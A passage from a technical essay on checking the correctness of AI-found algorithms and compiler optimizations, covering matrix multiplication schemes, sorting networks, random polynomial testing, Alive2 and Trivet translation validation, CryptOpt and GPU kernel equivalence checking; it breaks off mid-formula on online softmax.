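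A successful check also doesn't guarantee that the next run will succeed. A solver that has produced ten thousand valid proofs may still crash or produce an invalid one on the next formula. The check keeps the user from accepting a wrong answer, but the user still needs a correct one and can get it from the old program only if the input is small enough. A system that must always deliver an answer therefore needs some assurance that the new program will work before running it.

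## Finite checks that cover every input size

For some algorithms, one finite calculation establishes in advance that the algorithm is correct for every input. This works only when the algorithm follows a fixed formula and a theorem extends the result of the calculation to all the inputs the formula will be used on. Matrix multiplication is the best-known case.

### Strassen's seven products

Pietraho (2022), in *Fast matrix multiplication*, writes out the ordinary product of two 2-by-2 matrices, which takes eight multiplications, two for each entry of the result. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. If a12 stands for the entry of A in row 1 and column 2, and so on, the seven products are:

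- m1 = (a11 + a22)(b11 + b22)
- m2 = (a21 + a22) b11
- m3 = a11 (b12 − b22)
- m4 = a22 (b21 − b11)
- m5 = (a11 + a12) b22
- m6 = (a21 − a11)(b11 + b12)
- m7 = (a12 − a22)(b21 + b22)

The entries of the result are sums and differences of these:

- c11 = m1 + m4 − m5 + m7
- c12 = m3 + m5
- c21 = m2 + m4
- c22 = m1 − m2 + m3 + m6

To check c12, expand the two products:

m3 + m5 = a11 b12 − a11 b22 + a11 b22 + a12 b22 = a11 b12 + a12 b22.

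The unwanted term a11 b22 cancels and the correct entry remains. The other three entries work out in the same way.

Strassen's method is a *bilinear algorithm*. It multiplies weighted sums of A's entries by weighted sums of B's entries, then combines the products, again with weights, to get the output. Suppose there are r products. Let u_l(a) and v_l(b) be the weights of the entries a and b in product number l, and let w_l(c) be the weight of that product in the output entry c. The algorithm is correct if, for every choice of a, b and c,

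u_1(a) v_1(b) w_1(c) + … + u_r(a) v_r(b) w_r(c) = 1 if the term ab belongs in c, and 0 if it doesn't.

The term a11 b22, for instance, does not belong in c12. Its coefficient there gets −1 from m3 and +1 from m5. The term also occurs in m1, but m1 has weight 0 in c12, so the coefficient is 0, as required.

An n-by-n matrix has n² entries, so there are n² × n² × n² = n⁶ equations, or 64 for 2-by-2 matrices and 4,096 for 4-by-4. A computer can check either set in well under a second. Mathematicians call the table of required zeros and ones the matrix multiplication *tensor*. A set of weights that satisfies the equations is a *decomposition* of this tensor, and the smallest possible r is its *rank*.

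### From a small identity to every size

The expansion of c12 used only rules that matrices also obey, such as x(y + z) = xy + xz, and never swapped a factor from A with a factor from B. So a11, b12 and the other entries can themselves be matrices. If each is a block, a quarter of a larger matrix, the same seven products give the four blocks of the result.

That reduces one product of n-by-n matrices to seven products of half the size, and the program can split each of those the same way until it reaches single numbers. For n = 4,096 this takes twelve levels and 7^12 multiplications, about 14 billion, compared with 69 billion for the ordinary method. If a side is odd, the program can add a row and a column of zeros and discard them afterwards. Unlike the chain of references for MAX-k-CUT, this is a true induction, because the step from n/2 to n uses the same identity every time, so the 64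 equations cover every size.

The argument fails for formulas that rely on xy = yx, which is true of numbers and generally false for matrices. Shmuel Winograd published one such formula in 1968:

(a1 + b2)(a2 + b1) = a1 a2 + a1 b1 + b2 a2 + b2 b1.

For numbers, b2 a2 equals a2 b2, so a single multiplication yields a1 b1 + a2 b2 once we subtract a1 a2 and b2 b1. Each subtracted term involves only one of the matrices, so a program can compute it once and reuse it for many entries. For blocks, b2 a2 generally differs from a2 b2, so the result is wrong. Abraham Waksman's 1970 method multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with only 46 multiplications, but *alphaevolve matrix multiplication discovery* notes that it requires entries that commute and division by 2. It is correct for 4-by-4 matrices of numbers, but it doesn't work recursively on larger ones because blocks don't generally commute.

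### Schemes that AI systems found

Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 products. In 2022 AlphaTensor searched for schemes with fewer products by playing a game. The game starts with the matrix multiplication tensor, each move subtracts the contribution of one product, and the game ends when every entry is zero. The products used in a finished game satisfy all the equations, so they form a correct scheme.

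AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 products, but it works only modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. A sum that should be 0 may be 2, which passes a check modulo 2 but gives wrong answers on ordinary numbers. For 5-by-5 matrices, AlphaTensor reduced the number of products from 98 to 96. According to the encyclopedia article *Matrix multiplication algorithm*, other researchers soon reached 95 modulo 2 and 97 in ordinary arithmetic. Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* (2022) reports that the results prompted mathematicians to make advances of their own.

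In 2025, AlphaEvolve took on the same problem by evolving programs that search for decompositions, whereas AlphaTensor had searched for the weights directly (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). On 54 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve's programs matched the best known result 38 times and improved on it 14 times. The improvement that drew the most attention was a scheme that multiplies 4-by-4 matrices with 48 products and, unlike Waksman's, works when the entries are matrix blocks.

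Its weights include complex numbers, which is a drawback for multiplying real matrices because one complex multiplication takes three or four real ones. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a scheme without complex weights. The version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) works in any number system that contains 1/2 and needs 204 additions, subtractions and scalings besides the 48 products.

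For a single 4-by-4 matrix, the new method's 252 operations are more than twice the 112 that the ordinary method needs (64 multiplications and 48 additions). The new method saves work only when the entries are large blocks, which take far more work to multiply than to add. At n = 4,096, six levels of recursion use 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method, since (48/49)^6 is about 0.88.

### A bound certified in exact fractions

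The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, ω, is the smallest number for which n-by-n matrices can be multiplied in O(n^(ω+ε)) operations for every ε > 0. A scheme that multiplies v-by-v block matrices with r products shows that ω is at most log r / log v. Strassen's scheme gives a bound of 2.807, and the 48-product scheme gives 2.792. By 1990, theorists had already proved a bound of 2.376 by showing indirectly that good schemes exist for enormous matrices, without writing one out.

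These arguments end in a numerical optimization problem. Josh Alman and co-authors proved in 2025 that any set of numbers satisfying certain constraints gives a valid upper bound on ω, regardless of how they were found. The best set at the time gave 2.371339. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* lowered this to 2.371177. The team solved a larger version of the problem, with about 7 million numbers instead of 25,000. A new optimization method accounted for 0.000097 of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's changes to that method accounted for the other 0.000065.

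For a gain in the fourth decimal place, rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic are a real danger, because a solution that violates a constraint very slightly proves nothing. The team therefore rounded the finished solution to fractions and recalculated everything exactly. The main constraint is

E + M × Ω ≥ 8 log₂ 7,

where Ω is the claimed bound and E and M follow from the 7 million numbers. Logarithms such as log₂ 7 = 2.80735… are not fractions, so the verification replaces each one with a nearby fraction that makes the constraint harder to satisfy: slightly too high on the right, for example. If the inequality survives that, the true one holds as well.

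E depends partly on a maximum over infinitely many probability distributions, and no formula gives that maximum. The verification therefore uses a certificate, as the previous section described for other problems. The optimizer supplies one distribution and a set of multipliers, and a short lemma uses them to derive an upper bound on the maximum. The bound can safely replace the maximum because a larger value only makes E smaller.

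### The exponent is 9/4

The August record lasted only weeks. According to the history in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026), OpenAI's AI-generated proofs lowered the upper bound on ω to below 2.258 in September and to 9/4, or 2.25, in October. On November 24, another manuscript proved that no algorithm can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4.

OpenAI's proof of the upper bound did not construct an algorithm. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, gave one that returns to Strassen's pattern of a single block identity applied recursively. Its main trick is a cancellation among polynomials. Suppose a polynomial A has to be multiplied by c + 1 others, P_1 to P_(c+1). Pass multiplies A by only c combinations of them, each of the form P_j − z P_(j+1). Multiplying the j-th result by z^(j−1) and adding them all up gives

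(A P_1 − z A P_2) + (z A P_2 − z² A P_3) + … = A P_1 − z^c A P_(c+1).

If c is large enough, the two remaining pieces occupy separate powers of z, so one can read off A P_1 and then recover the other products one at a time by subtraction. The combinations are slightly longer than the original polynomials, which cancels out the saving so far. But Pass fits part of one more product into the gap between the two pieces, marking that part with a symbol ε that a standard technique removes at the end. Then c multiplications yield c + 2 useful results.

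Repeating this in many variables leads to a block identity whose exponent can come as close as one likes to

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

This is about 2.307 for c = 20, 2.261 for c = 100 and 2.251 for c = 1,000, and it approaches 9/4 as c grows. The resulting algorithm multiplies integer matrices of every size. The identity is far too large for anyone to list its coefficient equations, but the cancellation proves them all. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning its constant factors are too large for practical use.

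Several other people re-proved the upper bound. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, extended it from the complex numbers to every field (a number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide). They also showed that no combination of this proof's ingredients can give a bound below 9/4. Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, gave another explicit algorithm. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites a manuscript by Yuval Filmus that derives matrix multiplication from block identities and has its own Lean formalization.

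The lower bound has to rule out every possible algorithm, which no finite list of equations can do. Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If some algorithm beat 9/4, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would end up smaller than the minimum size set by a separate theorem, which is a contradiction.

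OpenAI formalized the exact exponent in Lean, along with related formulas for rectangular matrices. As Maier describes it, the formal statement concerns programs made of constants, inputs, additions, subtractions and multiplications. Each output must equal the corresponding entry of the matrix product as an exact polynomial identity, the same test that Strassen's scheme passed above. According to the theorem, the exponent is 9/4 over every field. The Lean proof doesn't cover programs that use division, although the manuscript does. It also leaves out the manuscript's lower bound for each size, which is n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions for n-by-n matrices.

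On December 5, a group called Go Check Yourself (GCY) rebuilt the Lean proof from its source and ran it through two separately written checkers. Both accepted the proof, which used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026).

The small cases remain open. For 4-by-4 matrices, the lower bound n^(9/4)/2 is only 12 multiplications, so a scheme with fewer than 48 may well exist. Checking the 4,096 equations would still be enough to confirm one.

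### Sorting zeros and ones

Some finite checks cover all possible values for inputs of one size. A *sorting network* is a fixed list of steps. Each step compares the values in two given positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. Testing a 16-item network on every ordering of 16 different values takes 16! runs, about 2 × 10^13, or nearly six hours at a billion runs per second. By the *0–1 principle*, a network that sorts every list of 16 zeros and ones also sorts every other list of 16 values, so 2^16 = 65,536 runs are enough.

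To see why, suppose a network fails on some list and leaves a 9 ahead of a 4. We can replace every value up to 4 in the original list with 0 and every larger value with 1, then run the network again. Each comparison still puts the smaller value first, unless the two values have become equal, in which case their order doesn't matter. Each position therefore ends up with the 0 or 1 that corresponds to its value in the original run, which puts a 1 ahead of a 0. So any network that fails on some list also fails on a list of zeros and ones.

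The saving grows quickly with size. For 20 items, the zero-one principle requires about a million runs, while testing every ordering would take 77 years. But checking a network for 16 items doesn't verify one for 17, which needs its own check. The principle also depends on the restricted form of the program. A program that counts the zeros in its input, writes that many zeros and fills the rest with ones would pass all 65,536 tests for 16 items but fail on every other input.

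AlphaDev's sorting routines for three, four and five items don't have this restricted form. Their instructions copy a value, compare two values, or copy a value or not depending on an earlier comparison. AlphaDev ran each program on test sequences and earned a reward for correct outputs and speed (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023, *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*). The researchers later translated the routines into C++, and the LLVM project adopted them in its standard C++ library.

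Testing only lists of zeros and ones is not enough for programs like these. In such a list, a < b and b < c can't both be true, so the tests would miss a fault that appears only when both are. As long as a program only compares and copies values, it handles the list 3, 1, 2 exactly as it handles 900, 5, 70, so testing each possible ordering once covers every list of that length. The tests have to include ties, because a program with one instruction for "less" and another for "greater" might do the wrong thing when two values are equal. With ties, three values have 13 orderings and five have 541, which is few enough to test them all.

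### Testing formulas at random points

A formula built from additions, subtractions and multiplications is a polynomial, and two polynomials are equal if all their coefficients match. However, there can be too many coefficients to write out. A product of 50 factors, each the sum of two variables, expands to up to 2^50 terms, about a quadrillion, while evaluating it at one point takes only about a hundred operations.

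The *Schwartz–Zippel lemma* says how much one such value proves. It applies to a *finite field*, which in the simplest case consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic that wraps around at a prime p. If two polynomials of degree at most d are different, they agree at a uniformly random point with probability at most

d/p.

With one variable this is familiar from school algebra. The difference between the polynomials is not zero and has degree at most d, so it has at most d roots among the p possible values. The lemma extends the bound to any number of variables. For d = 10 and p = 2,147,483,647, a wrong formula passes one test with a probability below five in a billion. (Freivalds' test from the previous section uses the same idea with d = 1 and random bits, which have two possible values, hence its bound of 1/2.)

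This is much stronger than the 3/N bound for ordinary differential testing, because two different polynomials disagree almost everywhere. The tester does have to choose p with some care, because a test modulo p can't detect a coefficient error that is a multiple of p. For example, AlphaTensor's 47-product scheme would pass every test modulo 2. Choosing a large prime at random makes it unlikely that the test will miss an error this way.

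*Mirage* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tensor optimizer that checks GPU programs with random tests over finite fields. The user supplies a tensor program as the reference, and Mirage generates candidates that split the work differently among kernels, groups of threads and single threads. It then runs the reference and each candidate on the same random integers modulo a prime and rejects the candidate if any output differs. Because the arithmetic is exact, the test needs no tolerance, and adding terms in a different order doesn't change the result.

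Division works in this scheme because every nonzero number in a finite field has an inverse. The exponential function in softmax and attention is harder, since e^x is not a polynomial. Mirage uses two primes, 227 and 113, chosen so that 113 divides 227 − 1. It calculates everything inside the exponential modulo 113 and everything outside it modulo 227, and replaces e^x with g^x, where g is a number whose powers repeat every 113 steps, such as 4. The replacement preserves the rule that matters for rearranging formulas, g^(x+y) = g^x g^y. Because Schwartz–Zippel doesn't cover such expressions, Wu and colleagues prove a separate theorem for programs with at most one exponential on any path from input to output.

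The primes are small so that the tests run quickly on a GPU, which makes a single test weak. For a polynomial of degree 10, the chance that one test misses an error is at most 10/227, or 4.4%, but four independent tests bring that bound below four in a million. The method can't handle ReLU, because ReLU depends on whether a number is negative and a finite field has no negative numbers. The tests also apply only to the array shape on which they run. They reduce the number of times the reference has to run, but it still has to run at that shape, so they don't help if it is too slow to finish once.

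### The code and the rounding

The 4,096 equations establish that a formula is correct, but the program that implements it can still be wrong. The program has to split matrices into blocks, add and discard the extra zeros, switch to ordinary loops below some cutoff and coordinate thousands of threads, and it can fail at any of these steps. The overflow at n = 46,341 would corrupt an otherwise correct implementation of Strassen's seven products just as easily as a simple triple loop. Mirage's tests come closer to the program because they run the candidate's own plan of operations, but on whole numbers instead of the decimals that the finished kernel will use.

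The identities also assume exact arithmetic. For example, Strassen's method computes c12 as m3 + m5. If a11 = 1, a12 = 0, b12 = 1 and b22 = 100,000,000, the correct entry is 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so b12 − b22 rounds to −100,000,000. Then m3 is −100,000,000 and m5 is 100,000,000, so the computed entry is 0. The ordinary method computes 1 × 1 + 0 × 100,000,000 and gets 1. Schemes that satisfy the same equations can lose different amounts of accuracy, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) offers a 48-product scheme intended to lose less.

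## Translation validation of compiler optimizations

Compiler developers have dealt for decades with the kind of gap that separates Strassen's formula from the code that implements it. While translating source code into machine instructions, a compiler rewrites the program many times to make it faster, and none of these rewrites may break it. In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation separately, using a second tool that tries to prove after every compiler run that the output correctly implements the source program. Necula applied this to the GNU C compiler in *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (2000). His tool compared the program before and after each optimization step and used heuristics to work out what the optimizer had done.

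The alternative is to prove the compiler itself correct. CompCert, a C compiler, has such a proof, written in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly called Coq). The proof covers every program that CompCert compiles, so individual runs don't need checking. But CompCert's developers designed it to be verified. Lopes and Regehr, in *Translation Validation of Bounded Exhaustive Test Cases*, consider existing production compilers too difficult to verify this way. LLVM, a production compiler for C, C++, Rust, Swift and other languages, had about 2.6 million lines of code in 2021.

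Nobody can prove in advance that a language model will always propose correct code, so the only practical option for AI-written optimizations is to check the result. A validator needs only the program before the change, which serves as the reference, and the program after it, which is the candidate. Compiler researchers call these the *source* and the *target*. It doesn't matter whether the candidate came from an expert, a model or random edits.

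### How Alive2 checks a rewrite

Alive2 is a widely used validator for LLVM, which Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, describe in detail. It works on LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), a simple instruction language in which LLVM does most of its optimizing. A check goes roughly like this:

1. Alive2 translates the source and the target into formulas that express each result in terms of the inputs.
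2. It adds the condition that the target does something the source doesn't allow. In the simplest case, this means that the two results differ.
3. It passes everything to an *SMT solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying logical and arithmetic constraints, or proves that none exist.
4. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample and the rewrite is wrong. If it proves that there are none, the rewrite is correct for every input covered by the formulas. If it runs out of time or memory, the question stays open.

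A compiler might replace (x × 2) / 2 with x, where x is a signed 8-bit integer, from −128 to 127. The solver searches for an x where (x × 2) / 2 ≠ x. One such value is x = 100. Doubling it gives 200, which doesn't fit in 8 bits and wraps around to 200 − 256 = −56, and half of that is −28. The replacement is wrong for all 128 values outside the range from −64 to 63.

In C, however, signed arithmetic must never overflow, so the compiler can mark the multiplication as non-overflowing. The solver now searches for an x where x × 2 fits in 8 bits and (x × 2) / 2 ≠ x. None exists, so the same rewrite is valid.

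A tester could try all 256 values here. Trying every value of a 64-bit x is impractical, while the formula becomes only about eight times as long. But a longer formula can be much harder to solve, especially if it multiplies or divides one variable by another. For example, with unsigned integers, rounding down x / y and multiplying by y never gives more than x. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* that Alive2 had not proved this for 32-bit integers after two hours.

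### Refinement

With the no-overflow promise, the two versions of the example still differ at x = 100. The source breaks its promise there, so LLVM gives its result a special value called *poison*, while the target returns 100. LLVM allows this because a compiler may replace undefined behaviour with anything it likes. As Lopes and Regehr explain in *Alive2 Part 1*, compilers often change the meaning of code in permitted ways, so Alive2 checks for *refinement* instead of equivalence. Leaving aside some further kinds of undefined value, a target refines its source if three conditions hold for every input:

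- If the source triggers immediate undefined behaviour, such as dividing by zero, the target may do anything.
- If the source returns poison, the target may return any value, but it must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.
- If the source returns an ordinary value, the target must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.

If the source is well defined on every input, refinement is the same as equivalence. Otherwise, refinement works in only one direction. Replacing x with (x × 2) / 2 and adding the promise would be wrong, because when x is 100, the source returns 100 but the target returns poison.

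An LLVM optimization once introduced a bug of this kind. It took code that added four signed 8-bit numbers in order, a + b + c + d, and regrouped the sum as (a + c) + (b + d) so that the processor could do two additions at once. The original additions were marked as never overflowing, and the optimization left that marking on the new ones. If the numbers are 100, −100, 100 and −100, the original running totals are 100, 0, 100 and 0, which all fit in 8 bits. In the new version, a + c is 200, which doesn't fit. Lopes and colleagues found the bug by running Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite, from which they reported 47 bugs in all. The fix was to remove the marking from the new code.

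Differential testing can disagree with a validator about programs with undefined behavior. At x = 100, the unoptimized program would typically print −28 and the optimized one 100. A test would report this difference as a failure, but the rewrite is valid because the fault is in the original program.

### Loops limit the sizes that a proof covers

Alive2 never runs the reference, so a slow reference isn't a problem in itself. But slow programs are usually slow because their loops run many times, and Alive2 has no single formula for a loop of unknown length. Instead, it *unrolls* the loop, replacing it with a fixed number of copies of its body, and excludes every input that would need more. If Alive2 unrolls a loop that adds up an array four times, the proof covers all possible values in the array, but only for arrays of up to about four elements, so a candidate that goes wrong at the thousandth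 element would pass.

When Lopes and colleagues tried Alive2 on 36 known LLVM bugs, it caught 29. One of the bugs it missed appeared only after about 65,000 iterations. The other six involved an infinite loop or a simplification in how Alive2 models memory.

Some optimizations need a high unrolling bound for the check to be meaningful. *Vectorization*, for example, rewrites a loop to process several array elements at once. If one pass of the new loop does the work of 32 passes of the old one, Alive2 has to unroll the old loop 64 times to cover just two passes of the new one. At higher bounds, the solver runs out of time or memory on more functions.

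Many checks end without a verdict for other reasons. Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 while LLVM compiled the database program SQLite, and compared about 12,200 pairs, each made up of a function before and after an optimization changed it. Alive2 proved 2,314 pairs correct and 38 wrong. Another 2,102 reached the solver's one-minute limit, 100 ran out of memory, and 7,543 used features that Alive2 did not support in 2021.

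### Aligning two loops

Validation is easier if the tool first identifies which parts of the original and optimized loops correspond. *LLM-Vectorizer* (Taneja, Laird and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's, to vectorize 149 short loops from a standard benchmark. Most of the vectorized loops processed eight elements per pass, so the tool unrolled the original loop eight times and the vectorized one once to make their work match. It also assumed that the number of iterations was a multiple of eight and that different arrays never overlapped in memory.

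The team applied four checks in turn, each to the loops that the one before had left undecided:

| Check | Loops checked | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | 149 | 0 | 24 | 125 |
| Alive2 with aligned loops | 125 | 26 | 17 | 82 |
| Alive2 after unrolling the C code | 82 | 28 | 18 | 36 |
| Alive2 on one array position at a time | 36 | 3 | 2 | 31 |

Altogether, the checks proved 57 loops correct (38%), refuted 61 and left 31 undecided. Of the 125 loops that had passed random tests, Alive2 refuted 37 (30%). In one of them, the original code read an array element only when a condition failed, but the new code always read eight elements, including some it might not be allowed to access. Such a read often has no visible effect, so tests can miss it.

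The 57 proofs cover only a single pass of the new loop and exclude lengths that leave a few elements over. Leftover elements are a common source of errors in GPU kernels, as the tests on other shapes showed.

### Proofs for any number of iterations

To cover loops of every length, a proof needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before the first pass and still holds after each one. By induction, it then holds however many times the loop runs. Liao and colleagues give an example in which the source loop divides by repeated subtraction. It starts with x = n / a (rounded down) and a counter q = 0. As long as x is at least b, it subtracts b from x and adds 1 to q. At the end it returns q. The target has no loop and returns n / (a × b), rounded down. With ⌊ ⌋ again for rounding down, the invariant is

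q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋.

For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the right side is 8. At the start x = 33 and q = 0, and the left side is 0 + 8. After one pass x = 29 and q = 1, and the left side is 1 + 7. Each pass raises q by 1 and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by 1, so the sum never changes. The loop stops when x is smaller than b, at which point ⌊x / b⌋ is 0 and q must equal the right side.

With 64-bit numbers and a = b = 1, the source loop could take up to 2^64 passes. The proof is equally short however many passes the loop takes, and it covers inputs on which the source is too slow to run.

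The difficult part is finding the invariant and proving that it holds. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, a tool that uses a language model to do this. Trivet first generates the outline of a Lean proof and settles the routine cases of undefined behaviour. GPT-5.5 then fills the gaps, and Lean checks the result. Trivet rejects the proof if the model has altered the theorem or either of the two functions. At the same time, the model proposes counterexamples, which Lean also checks.

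The team tested Trivet on 148 LLVM transformations, half of them valid. It proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones. The one it did not refute replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times with the product x × n. This transformation is wrong only when n = 0 and x is poison, because the loop then returns 0 without using x, while the product is poison.

Trivet and Alive2 were both tested on 30 of the valid transformations, which had no loops and used fixed-width integers. Trivet proved all of them, while Alive2 proved 20 and reached a two-hour limit on the other 10. This comparison favours Trivet, because the team chose half of the 30 because they were hard for Alive2. On the other half, Alive2 took less than a second per transformation and Trivet took about eight minutes. It would make sense to try Alive2 first and use Trivet for whatever Alive2 doesn't prove. Trivet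 can also prove a rewrite for integers of every width at once, which Alive2 can't.

So far Trivet handles loops only if the source has one simple loop and the target has none, and it doesn't support arrays in memory. It therefore couldn't check the vectorized loops above. *Quokka* (2025) uses models to find invariants for program verification more generally. A solver checks that each proposed invariant is true and helps prove the goal, so a wrong guess wastes time but can't lead to a false proof.

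### What language models have found

Most work that pairs language models with a validator concerns *peephole optimizations*, which replace a few instructions with a better sequence. *LPO* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extracts short sequences from code LLVM has already optimized and has a model suggest improvements. LLVM's optimizer checks the syntax of each suggestion and tidies it up. If the result looks worthwhile, Alive2 checks it. When Alive2 finds a counterexample, *LPO* adds it to the prompt and the model tries once more.

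One improvement saves an instruction in code that forces a number x into the range 0 to 255. The original code returned 0 if x was negative and otherwise the smaller of x and 255. The new code takes the larger of x and 0, then returns the smaller of that and 255.

The system found up to 22 of 25 missed optimizations that people had recently reported to LLVM. Souper and Minotaur, two tools that search without a language model, found 15 and 3. With the best model tested, feedback from failed checks raised the average number found per round from 10.4 to 15.6. The team also reported 62 missed optimizations of its own. LLVM's developers confirmed 28 of them and had fixed another 13, but they declined to act on 3, since even a correct rewrite may not be worth adding to a compiler.

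Validators have more trouble with longer programs. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, trained a model to speed up whole assembly programs, which averaged 130 lines and included loops, and they checked the results only with tests. During training, the reward was a program's speedup if it passed every test and zero otherwise. On 200 new programs, 95.0% of the model's versions passed every test, and the average speedup over a leading compiler's highest optimization setting was 1.46 times. The tests ran 96.2% of the lines, but nobody knows how many of the passing programs are wrong on other inputs. Wei (2026), in *Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization*, acknowledges that this assembly lacks correctness guarantees. *LLM VeriOpt* (2026) uses verification to guide the training of a model that optimizes LLVM code, so the reward doesn't depend on tests alone.

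In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) go beyond small rewrites to new algorithms. They give an AI agent a function written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. The agent has to produce a faster function and a proof that the two functions return the same output on every input. The original function is the specification, so nobody has to write a separate one.

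One of the functions finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. The reference tries both taking and skipping each number, so a list of 60 numbers already in increasing order produces about 2^60 combinations, too many to be practical. The agent's version works backwards through the list and records the length of the longest increasing subsequence starting at each number, which takes fewer than 2,000 steps on the same list. Differential testing could compare the two only on short lists, or on longer ones that are easy for the reference. The proof links each recorded value to the original recursion and covers lists of every length.

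Agents found faster versions with proofs for 156 of 189 such functions, though the median speedup was only 1.12 times. Ye and colleagues also translated 17 real applications from C, C++, Go and Rust into Lean. There, 92 proved rewrites made 47 of 51 usage scenarios faster. The average gain across all 51 was 12%. These proofs compare the new code with the Lean translation, and only differential testing checks the translation against the original application.

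### CryptOpt

CryptOpt (Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues, 2023) combines a random search with a checker built for that search. It optimizes the arithmetic behind elliptic-curve cryptography, which adds and multiplies very large numbers modulo a fixed prime, such as 2^255 − 19 for the widely used Curve25519. Programmers have often written these routines by hand in assembly because compilers produced slower code, but a mistake in one could compromise security.

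CryptOpt starts from code generated by Fiat Cryptography, an earlier tool that turns a mathematical description into simple code and proves in Rocq that the code is correct. CryptOpt translates this code into assembly and then improves it step by step:

1. It makes a random change, such as using a different instruction for an operation or moving an operation earlier or later.
2. It times the old and new versions on the actual processor.
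3. It keeps the new version if it is at least as fast, and starts again from there.

This is a simple form of evolutionary search and uses no language model. After the search, the checker compares the finished assembly with the code from Fiat Cryptography. It uses *symbolic execution*, which runs a program on variables instead of numbers, so that each output is a formula. It then rewrites the formulas from both programs into a standard form and accepts the assembly if they match. Suppose one program computes 2x + y, while the other shifts x left by one bit and adds y. Rewriting the shift as a multiplication by 2 makes the two formulas identical.

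So many 64-bit multiplications would be difficult for a general SMT solver to handle. CryptOpt's checker needs only a modest set of rewriting rules because the search makes only a few kinds of change. The checker might therefore reject correct assembly from a language model if the assembly used an optimization those rules don't cover.

The checker also has a Rocq proof that any assembly it accepts does the same as the original code. Alive2 has no such proof and depends on the SMT solver Z3, in which Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could make it give wrong answers. With CryptOpt, a single theorem connects the assembly to the mathematical description. CryptOpt's users still have to trust that description, Rocq and a formal account of what the processor's instructions do.

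The routines have no loops, so the checker needs no unrolling bound. Each proof covers all values for one prime, and it doesn't need to cover other sizes because a cryptographic standard fixes the prime. CryptOpt's code was significantly faster than the code that the compilers GCC and Clang produced. On recent Intel processors, it included the fastest known arithmetic for Curve25519 and for the curve that Bitcoin uses.

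### AlphaEvolve's changes to a circuit and to compiled code

Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on two programs at a similarly low level. One was the description of an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPU, a chip for AI workloads. AlphaEvolve proposed a rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. The rewrite had to pass what the white paper calls robust verification methods, which it doesn't name, and the chip's designers confirmed that it was correct. The tools that later turn the description into a physical layout found the same saving independently. These tools are supposed to remove only parts that don't affect the result, which is further evidence that the rewrite was safe.

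The other program was the FlashAttention code, which human experts had to confirm after the search because the evaluator used only random inputs. The code was compiler-generated IR that had already been optimized and was meant for debugging, not for people to edit. AlphaEvolve sped up the kernel, and it also sped up the steps that prepare the kernel's inputs and process its outputs by 15%. Alive2 could not have replaced the experts, because checking a GPU kernel also requires reasoning about thousands of threads that share memory.

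## Automatic equivalence checking of GPU kernels

Several tools from 2026 can analyze those threads using symbolic execution, the technique CryptOpt's checker also uses. Each tool derives a formula for every output cell of a kernel and compares it with the reference's formula for that cell. One comparison covers all input values, including the rare ones that random tests miss. But these tools require fixed array sizes, so each proof holds only for the sizes chosen.

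### How a kernel runs

All threads in a kernel run the same code, and each uses its own number to select its data. The threads are grouped into *blocks* of up to 1,024, and threads in the same block can exchange values through a small shared memory. Because threads can run at different speeds, one may read a memory cell before another has written to it. To prevent this, programmers insert a *barrier*, a point where each thread waits until all the threads in its block have arrived.

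Kernels written in CUDA, Triton and several other languages compile to PTX, the lowest-level GPU instruction set that Nvidia publicly documents. A checker that reads PTX can therefore compare kernels written in different languages.

### Two ways to compute softmax

Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, introduce their tool Volta with two versions of softmax. For two numbers a and b, the ordinary version uses two threads:

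1. Thread 0 writes e^a to shared memory, and thread 1 writes e^b.
2. Both threads wait at a barrier.
3. Each thread adds up the two stored values and divides its own value by the sum.

Symbolic execution gives this formula for the first output:

e^a / (e^a + e^b).

In 32-bit arithmetic, e^a overflows once a reaches about 89. FlashAttention avoids this with *online softmax*, which reads the numbers one at a time. It keeps the largest number so far, m, and a running total, d, scaled to match. For each new number v, it sets m′ to the larger of m and v, replaces d with

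d × e^(m − m′) + e^(v − m′),

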